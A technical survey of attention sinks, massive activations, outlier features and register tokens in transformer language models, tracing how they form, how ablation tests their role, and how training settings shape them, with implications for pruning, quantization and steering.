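# Training artifacts that language models come to depend on, and what they mean for safe model editing

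## The four phenomena and what it means for a model to depend on them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions in a large model and which training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Three of the four phenomena arise in trained transformers without anyone designing them. Attention sinks are tokens that draw most of the attention although they mean little, massive activations are a handful of internal values that grow thousands of times larger than the rest, and outlier features are a few dimensions that stay large for almost every token. Engineers add the fourth, register tokens, deliberately. These are empty tokens that the model can use for internal storage instead of real ones. The phenomena matter for editing a finished model because deleting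 what looks like a by-product of training can ruin it.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. LLaMA2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each place in the vector is called a dimension, and the number at a given token and dimension is called an activation. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text.

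The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. A block does not overwrite a token's vector; it computes an update and adds it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is the block's computation. The running sum is the residual stream. Since blocks only add, a large number that an early block writes stays there until some later block adds its negative.

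RMSNorm is the normalization step. It rescales a vector of $d$ dimensions to a standard length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

(The formula leaves out a learned gain for each dimension, which the next weight matrix can absorb.) If a vector has 4,096 entries, all equal to 0.2, RMSNorm turns every entry into 1. If two of those entries are changed to 2,600 and 1,500, the vector's length rises from about 13 to about 3,000, and RMSNorm turns the ordinary entries into roughly 0.004 and the two large ones into 55 and 32. The block then receives ordinary entries that are close to zero, even though their values before RMSNorm did not change.

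Blocks come in two alternating kinds. Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each contains many heads, and each head multiplies the normalized vectors by learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for every token. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

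with $d_{\text{head}}$ the number of dimensions in a query or key, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. This function, softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to exactly one. A head that has nothing useful to fetch must still place its full unit of attention somewhere. The sums run only up to $i$ because a language model may not look ahead, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to.

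Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. The version in the Llama models is

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big),$$

where the $W$s are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The block multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. After the last block the model normalizes once more and converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token.

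### Sinks, massive activations, outlier features and registers

An **attention sink** is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention although it carries little meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, though others had described the effect in 2019 under names such as "null attention". Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) fed a typical prompt to the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* and found that almost 80% of the attention went to the beginning-of-sequence token.

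The threshold for calling something an attention sink is a matter of convention. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. On texts of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B meet this threshold. With random tokens, 91% still do, so the meaning of the text has little effect. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also require that the token carry little information, since a head may have good reason to attend heavily to an important word. Under their numerical test, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's total by some large factor, for instance 1,000. Because each token's attention weights sum to one, the average total is also one, so with that factor no text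 of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink. The 0.3 test works on short texts, but Gu and colleagues concede that no principle determines that number.

A **massive activation** is a single value in the residual stream, at one token and one dimension, that dwarfs the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its name and mapped it (Mingjie Sun, the lead author, is not the Shangwen Sun of the 2026 paper). In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations that a short sentence produces at a middle layer. All lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text with neither a full stop nor a newline has only the two at the first token. Other models have their own dimensions and their own preferred tokens:

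| Model | Largest values | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B the values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 (a layer is one attention block plus one feed-forward block) and hold nearly steady until layer 30 of 32. They also vary little between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The tokens that carry them, which Sun and colleagues (2026) call spike tokens, are often the same ones that act as attention sinks. Sinks also form on unimportant tokens outside the original architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large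 Language Models* (2026) examines models that mix softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, and reports sinks at the first token, at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "the" and "of".

Sun and colleagues (2024) count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least, or around, 1,000 times the median. They call this criterion loose, and it does leave borderline cases open. In their LLaMA2-7B example, they do not count the fifth-largest value, although it is 157 and nearly 800 times the median.

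An **outlier feature** is a whole dimension that is unusually large for many tokens, and in large models for most tokens. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied these dimensions because they made large models lose accuracy when run in 8-bit arithmetic. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, they counted about 150,000 outlying values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. They call a dimension an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. They chose 6.0 because keeping all values of at least that size in 16-bit form was enough to stop the loss of accuracy. They chose the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million weights, would have exactly one outlier feature. These cut-offs are sensible for the models of 2022 but have no deeper basis.

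Massive activations and outlier features are both large values in a few dimensions, but they are different phenomena. If the residual stream at one layer is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, a massive activation is one cell and an outlier feature is a column. Two spike tokens in a text of 4,096 tokens make up 0.05% of positions, far below the 6% required for an outlier feature. A column of sevens and eights qualifies as an outlier feature, though none of its cells comes close to the 100 required for a massive activation. Sun and colleagues applied a version of the 2022 criteria to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, none of which was a dimension that held massive activations.

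Massive activations and outlier features sometimes occur in the same dimension. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which calls outlier features "residual sinks", reports that dimension 1423 of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also persistently large for most other tokens. But the paper also gives better evidence that the two are distinct, because some models have outlier features without massive activations. Qwen3-Next, whose attention includes a learned gate, has no value in its residual stream above 38.5, yet dimension 1572 stands out across tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which have a learned sink built into attention, show no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens, but they still have outlier features. Removing massive activations from a model therefore does not necessarily remove its outlier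 features.

A **register token** is an extra token with a learned starting value and no content of its own. In image models, each ordinary token stands for a small patch of the picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that 2.37% of tokens in the model DINOv2 had abnormally long vectors, mostly in background areas with little detail, and they introduced registers into image models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. DINOv2 no longer produced such tokens when trained with registers. Sun and colleagues later found that the largest DINOv2 model with registers had massive activations only in the third of its four registers. Registers are now standard in some designs; *ViT-5* (2026), an updated image transformer, includes four by default.

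### Three questions about dependence

A part of a trained model is load-bearing if removing it, without replacing it, harms the model far more than removing a comparable ordinary part. The comparison is needed because any damage might otherwise count as proof of importance. Sun and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B wrecks the model, while zeroing the same number of activations of middling size has no effect. Dettmers and colleagues likewise found that removing outlier features does far more harm than removing random dimensions.

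Papers on these features often slide from "the model collapses without it" to "transformers need it". Between the two lie three separate questions.

The usual way to test whether a finished model fails without a part is zero ablation, which replaces the part's value with zero and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Mean ablation replaces part of a model with that part's average value over many inputs and tests whether the model fails. The average is a constant, so it carries no information about the current text. If the model still works, it was relying on the value being there and not on any information in it. Models still work when their massive activations are replaced this way, which is why Sun and colleagues compare these activations to bias terms, fixed numbers that a model adds whatever the input.

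The gap between the two tests can be large even for ordinary parts. Li and Janson (2024) explain why in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Replacing a value can delete information that later computation needs, but it can also "spoof" that computation by giving it a value that suggests a different input or that never occurred in training. Zero is often such a value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly notes that all components share one residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can still disrupt relevant ones in later layers. To separate the two effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage. They tested the small language model GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention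 head or feed-forward block, the best constant caused 11% of the damage that zero caused. By their reasoning, the other 89% was spoofing. Even replacing values with their mean overstated the loss about threefold.

The average also has to be taken over the massive activations themselves, as Sun and colleagues did. Dimension 1415 or 2533 of LLaMA2-7B would average around 1 over all the tokens of a 4,096-token text, and setting it to that value in a spike token would amount to deleting the massive activation.

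No experiment on a finished model can show whether a model could be trained without the part, because a model may depend on a part that another design would have made unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head. It developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard model. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which the attention weights need not sum to one, and saw no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters.

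However, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single-layer softmax model needs a sink for one particular task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a special trigger token appears, and zero at all other positions. Any such model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention, which doesn't require attention weights to sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. Both results are compatible with the experiments. Whether a model can do without a sink depends on its attention function and what it must compute, and the theorem covers only one stylized task.

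Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, draws a stronger conclusion, which the evidence does not support. Vemula split the residual stream into two channels, one for working and one for the answer, and trained models of 160 and 290 million weights. An outlying dimension, strongest at the first token, reappeared in the answer channel, and Vemula takes this as a sign that massive activations are functional. But a simpler variant in the same experiment, which normalizes queries and keys, shrank the outlier by about three quarters at the larger scale with no meaningful loss in prediction. The outlier in Vemula's standard 290-million-weight model was also only 28 times the median dimension and no larger at the first token than elsewhere. By the definitions above, that makes it an outlier feature rather than a massive activation, so the experiment is weaker evidence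 about massive activations than the paper's title suggests.

### Four ways to change a finished model

Pruning removes weights, heads or whole layers to make a model smaller or faster. It is the closest of the four to zero ablation, since pruning a weight sets it to zero.

Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. In the simplest 8-bit scheme that Dettmers and colleagues describe, every number in a table $X$ becomes a whole number between −127 and 127:

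$$X_{\text{8-bit}} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,X}{\max|X|}\right).$$

One large value sets the scale for all the rest. Applying the formula directly to the LLaMA2-7B activations in the table above, whose maximum is 2,622, would round every value below about 10 to zero, leaving only the hundred or so largest of some 40,000 values nonzero.

Fact editing changes a small set of a model's weights to alter one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and ideally nothing else. The model then uses the new weights for every text it processes, including texts unrelated to the landmark.

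Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It usually adds a vector $v$ at some strength $c$ to the residual stream, so that $h$ becomes $h + cv$. The effect depends on the length of the token's own vector. Adding a steering vector of length 10 is a large change to an ordinary token whose vector has length 13, but normalization reduces the same change to almost nothing at a spike token whose vector has length 3,000.

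## How a massive activation forms and becomes an attention sink

In a Llama-style model, the first token of a text becomes a spike token within the first few layers and an attention sink immediately afterwards. Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the process, mostly in LLaMA2-7B. Early attention blocks turn the first token's vector towards one direction, which causes a feed-forward block to write values in the thousands into two of its dimensions. Normalization then reduces the vector to little more than those two values. The token's keys are therefore nearly the same in every text, and in many heads they get higher attention scores than other tokens' keys. Late blocks erase the two values before the model makes its prediction.

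### Attention acts on the first token as a fixed linear map

The first token can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score gives a weight of exactly one, whatever the query and key are, so each head passes on the token's own value vector unmixed. Let $\tilde h$ be the token's normalized vector, and let $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the matrices with which a head computes values and writes its output to the residual stream. The whole attention block then reduces to

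$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O^\top W_V^\top\, \tilde h = M\tilde h.$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the model's weights. Every later token receives a mixture of value vectors whose proportions depend on the text.

Later tokens cannot affect the first token. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, describe the first position as a closed system because its vector at every layer depends only on the token there. If a model's input always starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token, the vector at each layer is the same for every text, so its massive activations cannot carry information about the text.

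Almost any token becomes a spike token when it comes first. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in first place in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98% of the entries spiked in every model, including 31,887 of 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B. The same entries rarely spike at later positions. The entries that don't spike even in first place are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) have barely changed from their random initial values.

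### A feed-forward block amplifies the trigger direction

Sun and colleagues call a block that writes massive activations into the residual stream a step-up block. The models they examined have one or two each. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks in 32 layers, the step-up block is block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. In Qwen3-8B it is block 14 of 72.

To see how such a block works, take one output dimension $k$. Each hidden neuron $i$ of the block has a gate vector $g_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$), an up vector $u_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{up}}$) and an output weight $w_{ki}$ (an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$). The block computes

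$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h).$$

Sun and colleagues found that for spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU changes the gate values so little that they could drop it:

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top.$$

The result is a single number, which equals its own transpose, so replacing $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ changes nothing. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and therefore

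$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_m (s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2.$$

In ordinary dimensions no eigenvalue stands out. In the spike dimensions, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Normalization gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, so

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and the trigger direction $s$. With 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 for a vector that points in a random direction, so the block writes about $\lambda$. For a vector whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5, it writes 1,024 times as much.

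The single large eigenvalue comes from a few neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly parallel and whose output weights in the spike dimensions are very large. If $u_i = c\,g_i$, the neuron's term in $U_k$ becomes $c\,w_{ki}\,g_i g_i^\top$, which responds only to the direction of $g_i$. The same neuron feeds all the spike dimensions, so they rise together in a fixed proportion. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one of these neurons in LLaMA2-7B, number 7890. The first token both opens its gate and produces a large up value, while later tokens don't do both. Most of the neuron's output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for dimension 2533. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same neuron by a different method, and a second, number 10411.

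Mao and colleagues object to the approximation that drops SiLU. They compared the gate values before and after SiLU at the first token of six models. If SiLU had no effect, the cosine similarity and length ratio between the two sets would both be 1. LLaMA2-7B comes fairly close, with 0.97 and 0.81, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, has 0.30 and 0.12. The approximation therefore fails as a general description of these blocks. But the quadratic growth does not depend on it, because that growth requires open gates only in the few neurons that produce the spike. Mao and colleagues themselves prove that as one input dimension reaches a large value $x$, the block's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector.

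They also argue that a single input dimension of the step-up block controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B this is dimension 894, where the first token's normalized value averages about 8.8. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest entry to dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to dimension 0 or 1742 did not. Their test in the running model supports a weaker conclusion. They overwrote the first token's value in dimension 894 and measured the average share of attention it received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5 and dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Zero is in the range that had no effect, so deleting the signal in dimension 894 does not remove the sink. Either other dimensions can also trigger the block or a much smaller spike is enough to create the sink.

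The learned gains in RMSNorm can also contribute to the spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, where the spike arises in layer 7. There, the first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions with large gains, so it has a much larger norm after normalization than other tokens' vectors do. The feed-forward block remains the main source of the spike, and it doesn't need a gate to produce one, since *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in models with ungated feed-forward blocks.

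### The spike lasts until late blocks cancel it

Because blocks only add to the residual stream, the massive activations stay there once the step-up block writes them. The middle blocks also write to the spike dimensions, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the model, step-down blocks cancel the spike by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. LLaMA2-7B has one step-down block, block 62 of 64, while Qwen2.5-14B has four. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found the unusually large matrices $U_k$ only in the step-up and step-down blocks, so the same kind of amplifier creates and cancels the spike.

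The long plateau between the two is typical of models that use softmax attention throughout. In hybrids that combine softmax and linear attention, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* documents isolated spikes just before each softmax layer, which suggests that the spikes matter mainly to softmax attention. As softmax layers become more frequent, the spikes gradually join into a plateau.

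### Normalization makes spike tokens look alike

In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, RMSNorm reduced the spike token's two large entries from 2,600 and 1,500 to about 55 and 32, and each ordinary entry from 0.2 to about 0.004. Without the spike, the ordinary entries would have been about 235 times larger after normalization.

A second spike token with the same two large entries but unrelated ordinary ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99998 with the first, because the ordinary entries contribute only 164 to a squared length of nine million. Without the spikes, the similarity could be zero. The size of the spike barely matters. A token with 1,300 and 750 in the two dimensions also normalizes to 55 and 32, because normalization preserves only the ratio between them.

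The same collapse appears in measurements of LLaMA2-7B, where spike tokens differ before the step-up block and point in nearly the same direction after it. The evidence is more telling in models that don't start every text with the same token, since a fixed first token would look constant anyway. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-sequence token, the first token's direction is nearly the same for different inputs once the spike has formed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the beginning-of-sequence token from Llama-3.1-8B and saw different first tokens converge within two layers.

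The calculation above leaves out the learned gains, which weaken the effect. In the layer after the spike forms in LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues measured a normalized value of only 1.26 in dimension 2533, against an average magnitude of 0.0048 across dimensions. Without gains, that dimension would hold about 32 or 55, so its gain must be roughly 0.02 to 0.04. Some 4,000 entries of 0.0048 have a combined length of about 0.3, which is no longer negligible beside 1.26. The inputs that attention receives from spike tokens can therefore differ more than the simple formula implies.

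### How a constant key attracts attention

For the spike token above, nearly all of the key that a head computes comes from two rows of its key matrix $W_K$:

$$k \approx 55\,r_1 + 32\,r_2,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rows for the spike dimensions (with the learned gains absorbed into them). Every spike token in the model gets almost this same key. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, of which LLaMA2-7B has 128, while ordinary keys and queries spread over many more.

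Whether a spike token's constant key makes it an attention sink depends on the queries in each head. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest score almost regardless of the text. In other heads, the queries align better with ordinary keys, so attention follows the content and the spike token receives little of it.

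A sink's key may attract the most attention even when it is short. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B-Chat have much shorter keys than other tokens. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) offers a geometric explanation: queries and ordinary keys gather on opposite sides of the origin, so their dot products are mostly negative, while a key near the origin scores close to zero with any query. If the sink scores 0 and 1,000 other tokens score −10 each, softmax gives the sink about 96% of the attention. Not all sinks work this way. In the layer after the spike forms in LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found heads in which nearly every query has a positive dot product with the sink key.

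The geometry also explains a failure on long texts. Llama and most other recent open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with a token's position. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* reports that these rotations mix the two clouds when a text is longer than those the model was trained on. Some ordinary keys then get large positive scores and draw attention away from the sink.

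A sink's output can still carry some information even when its keys are nearly constant. Ruscio and colleagues varied the first token in Qwen-2.5-3B and obtained usable measurements for three heads in layer 5 that put almost all their attention on it. The token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the output in two of these heads, but 17% in the third.

### What sets the first token apart

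Full stops and newlines can reach the trigger direction in a different way. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of learned gains in RMSNorm, so early normalization steps leave them unusually long. Many early heads then direct most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, whatever comes before it. As with the first token, its attention output is close to $M\tilde h$, and the step-up block amplifies it. This doesn't explain why only the first full stop or newline in LLaMA2-7B carries massive activations, since later ones start from the same embedding.

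Experiments that force a later token to attend only to itself support the general idea. Li and colleagues did this to a token in the middle of a text, and it became a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same intervention on the sixteenth token in five models, without a beginning-of-sequence token. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.7% to 84% in LLaMA2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Sun and colleagues' account predicts the effect, because the forced token passes through the same matrix $M$ as the first token.

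Kiya and colleagues then tested whether a token must attend only to itself to develop a massive activation, or whether its attention output only has to equal a single value vector. They gave the models texts that repeat a single token. Attention can spread over such a text, but all the value vectors are the same, so averaging them gives the same vector. Llama-3.2-3B developed massive activations at every position, and they subsided after a different token interrupted the repetition. (Other researchers used repeated words to find the neurons responsible.) The results were consistent in three of the five models and weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B. In those three models, at least, a token can develop a massive activation while attending to other tokens, provided that its attention output equals a single value vector.

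The 2026 papers disagree about which property of an unmixed output triggers the feed-forward block. Li and colleagues argue that it is variance. Across many random texts, the attention output varies more at the first position than at later positions, where averaging evens it out. A token became a sink when they multiplied its deviation from the average output by a large factor, but not when they multiplied the whole output by the same factor. But a feed-forward block processes one vector at a time, so its response cannot depend on how much that vector would vary across other texts. Variance can describe what is unusual about first tokens, but the trigger must be a property of the individual vector. The repeated-token experiment does not settle the disagreement, because averaging identical vectors reduces neither their variance nor their purity.

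Length is another candidate. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. Peng and colleagues model value vectors as having length one and the same cosine $a$ with a common axis. If a token attends to them with weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

$$a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2.$$

This equals 1 for the first token and falls towards $a^2$ as attention spreads. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they measured a length of 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second and 0.59 for a token 64 places after the first. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the first two tokens have lengths of 1.04 and 1.03, which are too close to single out the first. Direction is the more plausible signal. Peng and colleagues also stress that an unmixed output keeps a more consistent direction across texts, and the $\cos^2\theta$ formula depends only on direction.

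Position encoding seems to play little part in forming the sink. RoPE cannot change the first token's attention output, because that token can attend only to itself and its attention weight is always one. RoPE could still make later queries attend more to the first key, so Kiya and colleagues gave that key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The share of heads with a sink in LLaMA2-7B fell only from 93.1% to 92.7%, and none of the other four models showed a large drop. The experiment did not alter the queries, so an effect from their rotation remains possible.

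Researchers also disagree about whether the sink belongs to the first position or to the beginning-of-sequence token. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that it belongs to the token. When they moved the token to a later position in Llama-3.2-1B, the sink followed it, and when they replaced the token with an uncommon word, the sink disappeared. But the first position still had a sink strength of 0.59 after they moved the token away. Peng and colleagues removed the token in the same model and found almost no change from the third layer onwards, where 90.9% of heads still had a sink, compared with 91.5% before. Together with the vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues, this suggests that either the first position or the special token is enough to produce a sink in Llama models. In Mistral-7B, however, removing the token cut the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute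 this to training with a sliding window, which hides the beginning of a long text from later tokens.

### GPT-2 reaches sinks by another circuit

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Unlike Llama, it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and a learned constant, the query bias $b$, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights.

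The query bias $b$ adds $b\cdot k_j$ to every token's attention score for token $j$. This term is the same for every query, so if one key has a large dot product with $b$, tokens throughout the text tend to attend to that key's token. The first-layer feed-forward block turns the position vector for the first position into very large values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices of later layers map these dimensions close to the direction of the bias, so the first token becomes the sink.

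Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens. In the unmodified model, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token 56% of their attention on average. The table gives the percentage of this attention that remained after each change.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention remaining |
|---|---|
| Remove the query bias | 45% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 3% |
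| Swap the first two tokens' position signals, as processed by the first feed-forward block | 6% |
| Make the same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 99% |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 18% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large dimensions | 65% |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 100% |

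The processed position signal contributes most to the sink. The query bias and the three dimensions also contribute, but much of the sink survives without either of them, so other parts of the model must help produce it. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B both write massive activations with an early feed-forward block, but the block has a different trigger in each model, and the resulting key attracts attention for different reasons. Sinks also appear in models without query biases, without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks. A change that removes the sink from one model may therefore leave it intact in another.

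### Secondary sinks in middle layers

The sinks described so far form early and last through most of the model. Wong and colleagues found weaker ones, which they call secondary sinks, that begin in middle layers. They examined long chains of mathematical reasoning in DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model built on Qwen. Some tokens, as far into the text as position 9,530, behaved normally up to layer 22, where a feed-forward block turned their vectors towards the direction of the first-token sink and made them much longer. These tokens carry little meaning, but by layer 19 their vectors already formed a cluster separate from those of other uninformative tokens.

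Secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers. When the feed-forward block writes a vector with a larger norm, the token attracts more attention and remains a sink for more layers. The sinks form distinct groups by starting layer and duration, three in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B. Wong and colleagues examined 11 model families and found secondary sinks mainly in Qwen models and models built on them, and not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. The sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more pronounced after further training on mathematics.

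Secondary sinks appear at about the depth where the first-token sink is weakest, and Wong and colleagues suggest that they may compensate for that weakness. The only evidence for this is the coincidence in depth, since the researchers did not remove the secondary sinks to see whether the first-token sink or the model's answers would change. Whether or not secondary sinks compensate for the first-token sink, examining only the first token and the early layers would miss them.

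## Why training produces them

No single cause explains all of these features. Attention sinks appear once a model begins to predict text well, because softmax forces every head to place its full attention somewhere. The size of massive activations depends strongly on training settings, especially weight decay. Outlier features arise in large part from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. According to a newer account, massive activations also dampen the training signals that gather at attention sinks.

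### Sinks follow the data and the loss

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 60 million weights for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened, until 18% of heads passed the 0.3 test. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, delayed the sinks and left them weaker, even with extra steps to compensate. No sinks formed when the researchers trained for the same number of steps on a small fraction of the text.

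Where the sink forms depends on the training data. Putting a random token at the start of every training sequence raised the share of heads with a sink there to 27%. With two random tokens at the start, the sink moved to the second token. When every sequence had the same token in second or third place, the sink formed on that token.

The loss and the attention mask also affect which token becomes the sink. A language model never has to predict its first token. When Gu and colleagues exempted the first five tokens from prediction, the sink could form on any of the five. The attention mask normally stops tokens from attending to later ones. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, removed this restriction for the first ten tokens, and the fifth became the sink. The first token's usual role as the sink therefore depends on the restriction.

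Replacing softmax with sigmoid attention removed most sinks because sigmoid scores don't have to sum to one. When Gu and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid scores to sum to one, 30% of heads had sinks, compared with 0.4% without rescaling. In models with a billion weights, sigmoid attention without rescaling cut the share from 45% to 2.5% and prevented massive activations, while the loss on unseen text rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

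Another experiment suggests that training leads heads to put spare attention where it adds almost nothing to their output. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. In 73% of heads the sink moved to this key, and none remained on the first token. When they made the fixed value vector large instead, the sink returned to the first token.

### Sinks and spikes respond to different settings

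Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the training of a Llama-style model with 7 billion weights. The baseline used 100 billion tokens, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Its β₂ setting controls how long past gradients influence its updates. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

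| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No lowering of the learning rate during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
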